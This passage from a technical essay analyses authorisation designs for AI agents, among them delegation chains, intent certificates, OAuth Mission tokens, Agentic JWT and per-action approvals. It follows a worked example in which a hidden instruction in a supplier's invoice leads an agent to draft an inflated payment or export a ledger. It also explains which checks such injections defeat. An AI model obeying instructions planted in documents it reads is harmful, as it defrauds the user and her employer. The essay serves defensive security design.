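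Nine cases from the same study better show the value of identity. aiAuthZ blocked all of them, while a version that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four. The five it missed involved an impostor using a tool that the real owner was allowed to use. A design in the style of AIP blocked none, but it lacked the separate policy engine that AIP's delegation tokens need. Kodathala wrote simplified versions of both rival designs, so the results show what each component contributes, not how the original products would perform.

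Kodathala tested the gateway with each of two models on 20 pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The gateway used a list of known payees to block all seven harmful calls that the models made, and any policy engine with the same list would have done as well. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. Neither model had let an attack succeed without the gateway, so the test showed no reduction in successful attacks.

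aiAuthZ also has to be the agent's only route to its tools. In trials with two agent programs, the models carried out the sensitive action with the programs' built-in tools and never contacted the gateway. And because the gateway has a copy of Dana's key, it could forge her signature, so its records wouldn't convince an outsider who distrusts the company.

### Do on-behalf-of tokens lose the chain?

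Since 2020, the token exchange standard has allowed nested claims that record the delegation chain. Token 3 uses them to name Dana, the invoice system and the assistant. Critics often object that token exchange loses this chain, and Prakash writes that an exchange produces a new token with no record of the original authorisation, but this misdescribes the standard.

Tallam (2026) makes a stronger version of the objection in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, which argues that existing policy engines reduce the chain to one member, usually the latest caller. Similarly, under the token exchange rule, the payment service can consider Dana and the invoice system, but not the assistant, when it decides whether to draft the payment. An investigator can still find the assistant in the record the next day.

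The chain can also be lost if the authorisation server issues an impersonation token, or if a second company's server does not copy the earlier actors into its own token. Even when the chain is complete, services have to trust the server that signed the last token, because the earlier steps have no signatures of their own. *AI Identity* concludes that no widely deployed token format yet contains a delegation chain that services can verify cryptographically.

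Tallam's remedy is to base each decision on the whole chain. The authority of the last caller is the set of permissions that every member has:

*A* = *P*(Dana) ∩ *P*(assistant) ∩ *P*(invoice system)

If Dana may read, export, draft and approve, the assistant may read, export and draft, and the invoice system may read, draft and approve, then the chain of calls is limited to reading and drafting, the only actions permitted to all three. A highly trusted service at the end of the chain can't add permissions that the assistant lacks, which limits the damage from a confused deputy. In Tallam's prototype of the policy engine, the rule held in every trial and decisions took a few millionths of a second. Tallam has not yet tested the complete system with a live agent.

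### When every link is genuine

The supplier's hidden line could still lead the model to draft a payment of 9,800 euros on the inflated second bill, even if each token names Dana and every program in the chain, each hop has only the permissions it needs, and the payment service checks the signed amount against the request.

Dana never asked for this payment, but she, the assistant and the invoice system are all allowed to draft payments, so the intersection of their permissions allows it. The transaction token contains 9,800 euros because that was the amount in the assistant's call, and the request to the payment service contains the same figure. Every signature is valid, and an auditor could trace the payment back to Dana without finding a gap.

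Narrower permissions don't fully solve this, because some harm comes from combining permitted actions. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that lets an agent read documents and send email. Dana may want the agent to do both in the same afternoon, but not to email the ledger to a stranger. The chain proves that the authority for each call came from her, but a service has to compare the call with what she asked for to find out whether she wanted it.

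## What counts as intent, and who states it

To compare a payment with Dana's request, the payment service needs a record of that request. People who write about agents use "intent" for several such records, which come from different people and programs. The table lists six and shows whether the hidden line in the supplier's invoice could change each one.

| Kind of intent | In Dana's case | Who produces it | Could the hidden line change it? |
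|---|---|---|---|
| Business justification | A record that her manager approved this month's payments | An approver, usually through a ticketing system | No, if the approver signs it, though a misleading request could win the approval |
| User's request | "Summarise last month's invoices and draft a payment for 4471" | Dana | No, if the service can authenticate her message |
| Interpretation of the request | Read last month's invoices, draft one payment | A parser or a language model | Only if that program also receives the invoice text |
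| Approved task (a "Mission" in recent OAuth drafts) | A written description of the job that Dana has accepted | Software proposes it, Dana approves it and a server records it | Possibly before she approves it, but not afterwards |
| Agent's plan | Open the invoices, find the bank details, draft the payment | The agent's language model | Yes |
| Agent's stated reason for a call | "Exporting the ledger to complete the summary" | The agent's language model | Yes |

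An attacker who controls the agent's input can influence both its plan and the reasons it gives, so neither can justify an action by itself. The other four can limit the agent as long as the attacker can't reach them.

Papers often don't specify which meaning of intent they are using. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, uses "intent" for the agent's plan, which it describes as provisional objectives that still need authorisation. It scores an intent's trustworthiness by multiplying trust in the tool by the expected safety of the tool's output. The formula doesn't include Dana's request, so the company's own export tool could score well even if she only wanted a summary. The survey leaves deciding whether to allow the call to a later stage.

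### Expressed, inferred and authorised intent

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) separates three of these meanings. It bases all three on what the user wrote, because a service can't observe what the user was thinking.

- **Expressed intent** is the request as the user states it in a trusted message.
- **Inferred intent** is what a classifier or parser takes that request to mean.
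- **Authorised intent** is the part of the inferred intent that the static policy and risk rules still permit.

Suppose Dana's employer doesn't let the agent draft payments above 1,000 euros. Her message asks for a summary and a payment of 1,240 euros. The parser infers both requests correctly, but only the summary is authorised.

The parser can also interpret a request too broadly. If it takes "summarise" to include exporting, and the static policy allows exports, the export counts as authorised intent even though Dana never asked for it. The static policy still limits the damage, because an interpretation can only narrow the agent's permissions. Zhu and Wang store the interpretation in a short-lived record called an intent certificate.

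In this design, only the authenticated user message can justify an action. Attachments, web pages, tool results, the agent's earlier replies and its long-term memory can inform the plan but can't authorise anything. This rules out the supplier's hidden line, but also genuine instructions that arrive the same way. If Dana's manager lists the approved payments in an attached document, Dana has to repeat them in her own message.

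### An approval record as intent

The phrase "intent-aware authorisation" had a narrower meaning in work on build pipelines. *Intent-Aware Authorization for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) starts from two jobs that share one SPIFFE identity, where a manager has approved a production release for only one of them. A check on identity alone would treat both jobs the same.

Avirneni distinguishes them with a justification token, a signed record from outside the pipeline that a person has approved the work. It might come from a change-management system or from PagerDuty, a service that alerts engineers to incidents. The sample token contains an identifier, a status, the approver's address, the source and a reason (an emergency patch), and is valid for five hours and 55 minutes.

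The job presents its SPIFFE identity to the credential broker. The broker verifies the justification token, which the job may supply or the broker may already hold, and passes the facts to a policy engine. One sample policy has five conditions, and all of them must hold. Here both jobs ask at 02:15, and job B's approval is still pending:

| Condition | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity is `spiffe://ci/org/deploy-job` | Yes | Yes |
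| Action is `push` | Yes | Yes |
| Resource is `s3://prod-release-artifacts` | Yes | Yes |
| Justification status is `approved` | Yes | No |
| Time is between 02:00 and 05:00 | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Allowed | Refused |

The broker then obtains 15-minute AWS credentials for job A. If the release manager withdraws the approval at 02:16, those credentials still work until 02:30, but the broker refuses to issue new ones. Other changes, such as a security alert or the close of a maintenance window, can end access in the same way. If the approval system is down, the broker should refuse by default, so an outage could delay the patch that would fix it.

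None of the sample policies uses the reason in the token. They check that an approval exists, and some also check its number or expiry time. The sample token also doesn't name the software the manager approved, so a compromised job with a valid approval could push a different build and still meet all five conditions. Adding a checksum of the approved build to the token, and checking it against the build the job is trying to push, would prevent this.

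Avirneni lists forged tokens, badly written policies and a compromised broker among the threats. The paper contains sample policies and short code simulations but reports no experiment. It presents the idea as an extension of attribute-based access control, in which a policy engine bases its decisions on facts about the caller, the resource and the circumstances. An approval is one more such fact, and the paper's main addition is that this fact is recent, comes from a person and can be withdrawn.

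An approval record is a reasonable stand-in for intent in a pipeline, where jobs follow fixed steps. It is much weaker for Dana's agent, because her manager's approval of the month's payments doesn't determine which call the agent should make next.

*Identity Control Plane* (Avirneni, 2025), published the same month, proposes one policy layer for people, workloads and automated jobs, which companies usually manage in separate systems. The layer converts their identities into a common format, and brokers issue short-lived tokens that record the actor, source system, time and purpose. Administrators could also test a request without carrying it out, or replay old requests against a new policy. Dana's employer could use the replay to see which of last month's payments a stricter rule would have blocked.

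The paper calls the dry run "intent evaluation" and elsewhere uses "intent" to cover the target environment, the code branch and the type of action. These are facts about the operation, not a person's reason for it. The paper gives AI agents one paragraph, which suggests tokens tied to a session and leaves proof of intent to future work. Avirneni hasn't built a prototype, and the performance figures, such as 50 to 100 milliseconds to issue a token, are estimates.

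### Purpose-based access control

Database researchers worked on a similar problem more than 20 years ago. A company might collect a customer's address for deliveries and promise not to use it for marketing. Ordinary permissions can't enforce this promise, because they specify who may read the address but not why.

Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, attach intended purposes to the data and require every query to state an access purpose, as in `SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing`. The purposes form a tree from general to specific. Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes, *A*, and a set of prohibited ones, *P*. The database permits a query with purpose *q* only if

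*q* ∈ below(*A*) and *q* ∉ below(*P*) ∪ above(*P*)

where "below" and "above" include the purposes themselves. Suppose a customer allows administration and direct marketing but prohibits marketing by email. Analysis is part of administration, so it passes, and so does marketing by phone. An emailed special offer fails. A query that gives only "direct marketing" as its purpose also fails, because it could include email.

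The rule is precise, but it depends on an honest statement of purpose. Byun and colleagues acknowledge that asking users for their purpose requires trusting them completely. They suggest instead either registering each application with a fixed purpose or inferring the purpose from circumstances such as the employee's job and the time of day.

A year later, *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) added a check on who may claim which purpose. For example, only email marketing staff responsible for service updates may claim that purpose, and only between 9 am and 5 pm. This stops a warehouse worker from claiming it, but one of those marketing staff could still claim it falsely.

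Roles also can't distinguish between one person's different purposes. Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard (2009), in *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, give the example of a physician who reads a patient's file once for treatment and once for research. They infer the purpose from the workflow that the access is part of. Their prototype checks every step of a workflow against the policy before letting the workflow start.

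In the 2004 design, the employee who stated the purpose also ran the query, so the database had no other source for the purpose. With an agent, Dana states the purpose and the agent makes the call, so a service can get the purpose from her instead of relying on the agent. This is an advantage, but her statement is an ordinary sentence rather than a choice from a fixed tree, so a program has to interpret it.

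Her request is also more specific than a purpose such as "payment". Jafari and colleagues pointed out this difference using the example of a customer who gives a bookshop her address to deliver her book, not other goods. They knew of no earlier model that captured the difference and left it to future work. A check that ties the agent to invoice 4471 is an attempt to capture it.

However, the two approaches protect different people. Purpose labels protect the people the data describes. If a supplier gave its contact details only for billing, and Dana asks the agent to use them for a sales campaign, the request passes an intent check because she asked for it. The company still needs the purpose label to stop it.

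### Four premises behind an intent check

For an intent check to protect Dana, four things have to be true:

1. She can state what she wants.
2. The statement that reaches the check is really hers.
3. Someone or something can turn the statement into permissions.
4. The service can compare an action with the statement.

Each premise holds in simple cases. If Dana signs a request to draft a payment of 1,240 euros for invoice 4471, a service can easily refuse a draft for 9,800 euros. Problems arise when requests are less clear-cut.

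### A vague request

Suppose Dana tells the agent to "sort out the overdue invoices". She might want a list, a set of draft payments or a polite email to each supplier. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) uses the example "fix this bug" and argues that even a perfect model couldn't resolve some of these ambiguities, because the request doesn't contain the necessary information.

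The agent can ask the user to state their intent. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which clarifying questions improved task success by up to 74%. Zhu and Wang require clarification when the interpretation is uncertain. Sometimes the user can't answer yet. For example, a user might ask an agent to find duplicate records and then delete the one the user chooses. Zhu and Wang split this request in two and permit the deletion only after the user has picked the record and confirmed.

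Users can also set limits directly, for example with a rule that the agent may read only one project folder. A program can check such a rule without guessing what anyone meant. Current products mostly work this way. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 16 let people set boundaries, 15 ask for approval during a task, 14 accept written policies, and none check actions against the user's original prompt.

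They conclude from the survey that direct human input is more reliable than inference from a prompt. The survey is weaker evidence for that than they suggest, since companies may not have adopted a method that researchers proposed only recently. Still, the first premise seems safe only if the check allows for a follow-up question to the user.

### A reason written by a misled agent

Suppose the hidden line leads the model to call `export_invoices` with the reason "Dana needs a full copy for the month-end summary". Like the justifications in Hartman's broker design, this reason can be logged as evidence but cannot serve as permission.

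In *EPISTEME* (2026), a design for coding agents, the agent can't run a shell command without declaring what kind of act it is and why. The software around the model rejects badly formed declarations. Otherwise, it runs the command, compares the workspace before and after, and records any mismatch with the declaration. A command declared as read-only that changed a file would presumably count as a mismatch. This helps an investigator find mistakes, but only after the command has run. The check also wouldn't record a mismatch for an export that the agent declared as an export, because the declaration would match the effects.

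*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) moves the check before the action and treats the agent's explanation as an untrusted claim. The server refuses the call if the explanation names a different tool from the one in the call, or claims permission that the current policy denies. It sends the call for review if the explanation leaves out an external destination or a limit on quantity. A persuasive explanation therefore can't override the policy, although a consistent explanation for a permitted export could still pass.

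So the statement has to come from Dana, through a channel the agent can't write to. Even then, she can accidentally hand her authority to someone else. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions. If Dana does this with the supplier's invoice, her message is authentic, but the supplier decides what it means. A service could refuse to treat text in a file as instructions, as Zhu and Wang do, but it would then have to refuse part of her request.

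### A necessary step that nobody mentioned

Dana asks for a draft payment. To prepare it, the agent has to look up the supplier's bank details, a step she didn't mention and may not know about. A check that permits only what she said would block the payment, but one that permits anything useful would give the agent too much freedom.

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, offer a more exact test. An action is for a purpose only if it is not redundant, meaning that the same sequence of actions without it would fail to achieve the goal. This is a looser requirement than necessity. If the agent could find the bank details in either the supplier register or an old payment, neither lookup is necessary. But once the agent has chosen the register, removing that lookup leaves it without the details, so the lookup counts as part of the task.

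Exporting the whole ledger is redundant for drafting one payment, so the test would flag it. The test works less well for the summary. If the agent writes the summary from the exported ledger, removing the export leaves nothing to summarise, so the export passes even though reading one month of invoices would have been enough. To exclude it, someone has to count unnecessary disclosure as a harm and compare the agent's plan with better ones. Tschantz and colleagues compare plans using a mathematical model of the available actions and how well each serves the purpose, but somebody has to build that model. They designed the method mainly for auditors, who can see the whole sequence of actions, whereas a service deciding on the third call has no record of the fourth.

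Automatic rule-writing also misses needed rules. Wang and colleagues cite a system whose language model produced about 71% of the rules it should have.

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) suggests how much legitimate work a strict check can block. Its system compares important values in each call, such as a destination, with the user's intent. When it could ask the user to confirm a value it was unable to trace, 93.3% of legitimate tasks succeeded, compared with 46.7% when it couldn't. The main benchmark was synthetic, and the tests supplied the correct intent in advance instead of extracting it from a request. Even with the correct intent, many tasks succeeded only when a person could fill in what it left out.

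### One action that serves two purposes

The supplier's invoice gives a new bank account, and the agent drafts the payment to that account. Dana wants this if the supplier has changed banks, but it is theft if a fraudster has altered the invoice. The agent makes the same call in both cases, and the call relates to her request in the same way.

Tschantz and colleagues describe a physician who sends an X-ray to a private practice he owns. He may want a better diagnosis or the fee. An auditor who sees only the actions can never be sure which, but can sometimes rule a purpose out. If no good plan for treating the patient includes the referral, it wasn't for treatment; otherwise, it might have been. An intent check has the same limit, since it can more easily show that an action doesn't fit Dana's request than that she wanted the action.

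This is harder still when someone has two purposes at once. In another of their examples, a man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. He would drive to either one alone, but he has time for both only if he flies, so neither event by itself explains why he flies. Similarly, an agent that combines Dana's request with a colleague's could make calls that fit neither request when a service checks them against each one separately.

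*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) objects to the term "verified intent" and criticises the name of a standard from Mastercard and Google, "Verifiable Intent". A system can predict that a call will stay within budget and later confirm that it did. It cannot confirm what a user intended in the same way, so the paper argues that any judgement of intent is only an estimate.

This is right about what software can check, but it may be too strong, because Dana can look at the draft and say whether she wanted it. Her answer is imperfect evidence, since she may not notice the new account number either. But she can phone the supplier before the draft becomes a payment. That would settle whether the account is genuine, which no comparison with her original request could do.

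## Binding access tokens to an approved task

Suppose Dana phones the supplier, learns that the new bank account is false, and cancels the whole job at 9:20. Her agent still has an access token and a refresh token for the invoice system. The invoice system will keep accepting the access token because its signature is genuine, it hasn't expired, and its scope covers drafting payments. OAuth has no record connecting the token to the cancelled job.

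Dana could cut off the agent's access altogether, but that would also stop its other work for her. If the agent obtained separate tokens for the invoice system, the supplier register and the email service, someone would have to find and revoke each one.

*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that the authorisation server keep a record of the approved task, called a Mission, and tie every token for the task to the Mission. The paper is an individual Internet-Draft, first published in July 2026. It includes test values so that programmers can check their hash calculations, but reports no trials. It builds on the Kasselman draft, which covers how an agent proves its identity but leaves open how the agent's task becomes a set of permissions.

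### What Rich Authorization Requests leave out

OAuth has had a more precise alternative to scopes since 2023. Under Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), a client describes the access it wants in a structured field called `authorization_details`. Each entry has a type, which determines how the server interprets the rest. For Dana's original payment, an entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "payment_draft",
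  "actions": ["draft"],
  "invoice_id": "4471",
  "amount": { "value": "1240.00", "currency": "EUR" }
}
```

An invoice system that enforces this entry would refuse a draft for 9,800 euros. But the entry doesn't record whether Dana wanted the draft for this month's payments or for a test of new accounting software, and it wouldn't change if she cancelled the job.

OAuth's other records don't fill the gap. McGuinness points out that a token's identifier refers to the token, not the task, and that a consent record proves someone approved something but doesn't govern the work that follows. The OpenID Foundation's Grant Management specification comes closest. It keeps a lasting record of what a user has consented to, which the user can revoke, but that record doesn't include the task.

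This hardly matters for a single payment with a five-minute token, and McGuinness advises using ordinary OAuth in such cases. A Mission is meant for jobs that need several tokens or several services.

### From a request to a Mission

McGuinness's worked example is a longer job of the kind Dana might delegate, in which an agent reconciles a quarter's invoices and posts small corrections. Adapted to her company, it starts with the agent's software sending the authorisation server a description of the task, called a Mission Intent:

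```json
{
  "goal": "Reconcile July-September invoices, post corrections under 500 euros",
  "resources": ["https://invoices.example.com"],
  "constraints": ["Only invoices from July to September 2026"],
  "success_criteria": ["Every correction cites an invoice"],
  "expires_at": "2026-12-31T23:59:59Z",
  "controls": { "max_derivations": 200 }
}
```

The software sends this directly to the server instead of passing it through Dana's browser, where it would be easier to alter. The server treats it as an untrusted proposal. It then works out which permissions the task needs, in the format of Rich Authorization Requests. McGuinness calls the result the Authority Set:

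| Action | Limit | Can a sub-agent use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Issued between 1 July and 30 September 2026 | Yes |
| Post corrections | At most 500.00 euros each | No |

Next, Dana logs in and reviews the request on the authorisation server's own page. The page must show her the Authority Set, not just the goal, because the goal doesn't determine what the agent can do. It must also make text from the agent look different from the server's own text, so that a cleverly worded goal can't be mistaken for a permission.

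If she approves, the server creates the Mission and marks it active. The agent can then obtain short-lived access tokens, each containing some or all of the approved permissions and a claim like this one, with the long values shortened:

```json
"mission": {
  "id": "msn_8Rf...",
  "issuer": "https://login.example.com",
  "authority_hash": "sha-256:l3K..."
}
```

The invoice system enforces the permissions in the token without contacting the authorisation server. If it doesn't recognise one of the limits, it must refuse the request. An older service that checks only scopes would not enforce the 500-euro limit.

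### What the two hashes prove

When Dana approves, the server computes two hashes (checksums). One covers the Mission Intent and the other covers the Authority Set:

- intent hash = SHA-256(*c*("mission-intent", issuer, Mission Intent))
- authority hash = SHA-256(*c*("mission-authority-set", issuer, Authority Set))

Here *c* puts the data into a standard form, with sorted field names and no stray spaces, so that two programs always hash the same bytes. The label stops anyone from passing off one hash as the other, and the issuer's address stops anyone from moving a record to a different server.

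McGuinness keeps the hashes separate because they have different uses. A service enforces permissions and may never receive the description of the task, while an auditor may want to check the description alone. A service that receives only part of the Authority Set can't recompute the authority hash, but it can log the hash so that an auditor can later match the call to the approved permissions.

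The standard Mission claim includes the authority hash but not the intent hash, so by default the intent hash stays in the authorisation server's own record. Someone who controls that record could rewrite the task and compute a new hash to match. An auditor would need a copy of the original hash from another source to detect the change.

Neither hash proves that Dana understood the task or that the server displayed it accurately. A faulty approval page could show her one set of permissions while the server recorded another, and both hashes would still be correct. A companion draft adds a third hash over the information prepared for display, but it doesn't cover what appeared on her screen.

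### Narrower tokens and revocation

The agent can ask for a token that covers only part of the Authority Set, such as one that only allows reading invoices. The server must check that every permission in the new token fits within one that Dana approved. The resource and actions must fall within the approved ones, and every approved limit must remain, either unchanged or stricter. The agent therefore can't get a token for reading invoices without the July-to-September limit.

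A sub-agent obtains its token through token exchange, and the server leaves out any permission not marked as delegable in the approved set. In this example, the sub-agent could read invoices but not post corrections.

If Dana revokes the Mission at 9:20, the authorisation server rejects every later request for a token under it, including refreshes and exchanges by sub-agents. A five-minute token issued at 9:19 still works until 9:24, unless the invoice system checks the Mission's status with the server on each call, which is optional. One revocation covers all the services involved, so nobody has to track down separate tokens.

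The example also limits the agent to 200 token requests. If each token lasts five minutes and the agent uses them one after another, it has access for at most 16 hours and 40 minutes, but the limit doesn't restrict how many calls it makes in that time.

The basic design doesn't detect when a task is finished. A Mission can be active, revoked or expired, and the server may not use the success criteria to decide anything. If the agent finishes the reconciliation in October and nobody revokes the Mission, the agent can keep getting tokens until 31 December. An optional companion draft adds a way to mark a Mission as complete, but someone still has to mark it. Dana would do better to set an early expiry date and approve an extension if the work runs late.

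### What an active Mission still allows

A token issued for an approved task can still authorise the wrong action. Suppose an invoice from August contains a hidden instruction to post a 499-euro correction in the supplier's favour. The agent is allowed to post corrections and the amount is below the limit, so the invoice system accepts it. The limit applies to each correction separately, so 40 of them could cost the company 19,960 euros. An experimental companion draft covers running totals.

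McGuinness acknowledges that the draft doesn't test whether an action serves the purpose of the Mission, and that it can't express a rule such as letting an agent read secrets and write documents but not write the secrets into the documents. For agents that take consequential actions on their own, McGuinness recommends a second layer that checks each action. The blog post *What Runtime Enforcement Adds* says this layer decides whether the agent may act right now.

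Revocation also can't undo anything. If the agent posted a correction at 9:15, cancelling the Mission at 9:20 doesn't reverse it.

Translating the task into permissions is a harder problem, because McGuinness deliberately leaves it to each authorisation server. Two servers may derive different permissions from the same Mission Intent. Small errors are also easy to make, as the draft's own example shows. The goal is to post adjustments under $500, but the permission sets a maximum of $500.00, so the service would accept an adjustment of exactly $500, which the goal rules out. The success criterion that each adjustment must refer to an invoice doesn't become a permission rule.

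McGuinness prefers that the client propose exact permissions and the server narrow them according to its policy. The same proposal and policy version must always give the same result, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation. A server may instead use a language model to derive permissions from the written goal, but the result may differ between runs. McGuinness advises against this method where different vendors' systems need to agree.

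When the client has to specify exact permissions, much of the work of translating the task into permissions moves to the agent's side. Another blog post, *Open-World OAuth Still Needs Mission Shaping*, describes how hard it is to turn an approved task into properly limited requests when the agent meets unfamiliar tools and services. If the agent's software requests too much access, the server's policy and Dana's review are the remaining safeguards. She might notice a permission to export the ledger, but she is less likely to notice a date range that is a month too long.

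### Agentic JWT ties tokens to registered workflows

Agentic JWT, which identifies an agent by a checksum, also puts an `intent` claim in each token. Goswami writes that the claim ties the agent's action to the user's intent, but it contains neither the user's words nor a task the user approved. It identifies a workflow that a developer registered in advance, and the current step. For Dana's reconciliation, the claim might look like this:

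```json
"intent": {
  "workflow_id": "quarterly_reconciliation",
  "workflow_step": "post_correction",
  "initiated_by": "orchestrator",
  "executed_by": "ledger_agent",
  "delegation_chain": ["orchestrator", "ledger_agent"],
  "execution_context": { "quarter": "2026-Q3" }
}
```

Agentic JWT's library tracks which agent called which and what step of the workflow they have reached. When an agent needs a token, the authorisation server checks that the workflow allows this step at this point and that the delegation chain is valid. This works well against an agent that skips a required step. For example, if the workflow requires a manager's review before a correction, the server can refuse to issue a token for the correction until the review is done.

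But the agent's language model chooses the workflow. If the company has also registered a workflow for exporting the ledger, and a hidden instruction leads the model to start it, every step will match and the token will correctly show that the agent is following the export workflow, even though Dana asked for a reconciliation. Her approval of the Mission would prevent this, because the Mission's permissions don't include exports.

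Registration also takes away much of an agent's flexibility. The company has to register every new workflow before an agent can use it. Goswami suggests a script that works out the workflows from the source code, but hasn't built one. Companies can turn workflow tracking off, but they then lose the protection it provides.

The published evidence for Agentic JWT is thin. Goswami's test covers 12 threats, but the paper omits the full results. The paper also reports two different figures for overhead, under one millisecond in the abstract and under two in the introduction.

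### Missions in AAuth

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, is designing AAuth, a protocol specifically for agents. *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026) describes an optional layer in which the agent proposes what it intends to do. A party called the Mission Authority approves the proposal and may add to it, and the system evaluates each later authorisation in the context of the approved Mission. According to the blog post *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*, draft 01 of the main AAuth protocol makes Missions part of the protocol itself.

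Both designs have a proposal, an approval and a lasting record. McGuinness adds these to OAuth, so companies can keep their existing authorisation servers and much of their other software. Hardt starts from a new protocol, which avoids OAuth's constraints but requires changes to more of the services involved.

The designs also differ in what their signatures and hashes protect, and in who has to translate the task correctly:

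| Design | What the signatures and hashes protect | Who translates the task |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Mission | The submitted task and the derived permissions, as the authorisation server recorded them | The agent's software and the authorisation server, with the approver's review |
| Agentic JWT | The registered workflow, the current step and the delegation chain | The developer who registers the workflow, and the language model that selects it |
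| AAuth Mission | Tokens issued for the Mission, with countersignatures from the Mission Authority | The agent, which writes the proposal, and the Mission Authority, which may add to it |

Each of these protects Dana's original sentence only if the software copies it into the record unchanged. In the OAuth version, the authorisation server records Dana's approval and she signs nothing herself, so an outsider who distrusts the server has little reason to believe the record. Ganesan's design is stronger here because Dana signs the mandate with her own passkey.

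### Why the agent's own window isn't enough

The agent's software draws its own window and reports what the user clicked. Faulty or compromised software could show Dana a correction of 49 euros, submit one of 490, and report that she approved. It could also report a click that never happened. Her approval is therefore reliable only if the authorisation server collects it from her directly.

In McGuinness's draft, it does this on a web page when the Mission begins. That works well for someone who has just started a task at a computer, but less well for Dana if the agent needs another permission while she is on a train.

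Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard, handles the second case. The agent contacts the authorisation server directly, specifies whose approval it needs and what access it is requesting, and receives a reference number. The server contacts Dana through a separate device, usually her phone, where she proves her identity and accepts or refuses the request. Meanwhile, the agent checks back using the reference number and receives a token only if she accepts.

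The agent can't fake Dana's answer, but it can influence what she is asked, because CIBA lets the client supply a short message for her phone. An agent misled by the supplier's invoice might write "Routine correction for August". The server should therefore show her its own description of the permission it is about to grant, as McGuinness requires for Missions. CIBA also makes it easy to send a person many requests, which brings back the problem of users tiring of them.

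A Mission has exactly one accountable approver. Many companies require two people to approve large payments, and McGuinness leaves them to collect the second approval outside the protocol. Companies must set a minimum login strength for approving high-risk Missions, such as those that allow irreversible actions. The agent's request can raise that minimum but can't lower it.

### One approval for the task or one for each action

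Suppose the reconciliation needs 120 corrections and Dana takes 20 seconds to check each one properly. Approving them individually would take 40 minutes. If she has only ten minutes, she can spend five seconds on each, which is barely enough time to open the invoice. With a Mission, she reviews two permissions once instead of approving each correction.

It is plausible that people stop reading repeated prompts, but the evidence here is indirect. NIST's comparison with login attacks doesn't show how often someone reviewing an agent's actions would catch one bad correction among 119 good ones. The survey by Wang and colleagues shows that approval during a task is common, but not how well it works. McGuinness sets detailed rules for the approval page but doesn't test them on users.

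The two kinds of approval also have different weaknesses. Dana normally approves a Mission before the agent opens any invoices, so the supplier's hidden text can't affect what she sees. But she can't yet know which corrections the agent will try to make. When she approves a single correction, she can see the amount and the supplier, but by then the agent has read the invoice, and its explanation may repeat the supplier's false story.

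A person's approval of a single action is also better evidence of what they agreed to. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft from August, describes a receipt in which a person signs the exact details of an action after confirming their identity on their device. Other organisations can verify the receipt without relying on the company that runs the agent. If the supplier later disputes a correction, Dana's employer could show that she approved that specific correction, whereas the Mission shows only that she allowed corrections up to 500 euros.

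It seems best for Dana to approve the Mission once and sign separately for the few actions that would be expensive or hard to reverse. If the threshold were 300 euros and six of the 120 corrections exceeded it, she would make seven decisions instead of 120 and could examine each one properly. However, someone has to choose the threshold, and an attacker who knew it could keep every correction just below it.

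### What a stated purpose reveals

A Mission can reveal more than an ordinary request to read an invoice because it can also record why someone wants to read it. Suppose Dana writes that she wants the agent to reconcile the invoices "before we decide whether to dismiss the bookkeeper". The authorisation server now has a sensitive fact that it didn't need in order to grant access, and the company must keep that fact for as long as its audit rules require.

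The goal isn't sent with the tokens, so the invoice system won't receive it. However, the permissions in a token can reveal much about the task, including business limits such as the 500-euro maximum. McGuinness recommends issuing a separate token for each service, containing only the permissions that service needs. Goswami's tokens also reveal task details because they name the workflow and its current step. He suggests encrypting those fields or replacing the names with meaningless labels.

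Services can link a person's activities across separate tokens because every token under a Mission contains the same Mission identifier, even when the Mission extends to another company. As with a shared agent identifier, the risk is greatest for a personal agent. If Dana's agent contacted her bank, a solicitor and an estate agent under one Mission, the three could compare records and might guess that she was preparing for a divorce without reading the Mission's goal.

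McGuinness replies that this linking is deliberate. A shared identifier lets services and auditors connect each token and log entry to the task that someone approved. Without it, an investigator would have to piece the task together from separate logs. The draft suggests limiting who receives the identifier, but leaves to future work a version in which each service would see a different identifier and only the issuer could connect them.

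Different identifiers wouldn't be enough, because the authority hash is also the same in every token. Even a single service may be able to learn something from the hash. It contains no random value, so the bank could guess the rest of the Authority Set, compute the hash and check whether it matched. The guess would have to be exact, but guessing correctly is easier if many people's agents use the same standard permissions.

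The reply is convincing for Dana's work at the company, because her employer has a legitimate interest in tracing payments and either owns the services or has them under contract. It is much weaker for a personal agent, since Dana gains little from an audit trail that her bank and her solicitor can share. A personal agent could use a separate Mission for each service, but Dana would then have to approve and cancel each Mission individually.

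## Checking tool calls against the request with fixed rules

Several research groups have built prototypes of the second layer that McGuinness recommends, which checks each action as the agent attempts it. In each prototype, a program turns the user's request into limits, and ordinary code tests every tool call against them. A language model may help write the limits, but it doesn't make the final decision. The code therefore always gives the same result for the same call and limits, and hidden text in an invoice can't make it allow a call that the limits forbid.

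In *Progent* (2025), an early example, a language model writes a policy of permitted and forbidden calls and revises it as new information arrives. Fixed rules check each call's tool name and arguments against the policy. *PACE* (2026) is stricter because it compiles the limits only from the authenticated request, so model-written text can't create or widen a permission.

This design can fail when the limits are wrong, because the code enforces them anyway. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which tests a related design on coding agents, reports that some attacks still succeeded because injected text had led the system to grant the permission the attacker wanted.

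### Two intent certificates for Dana's request

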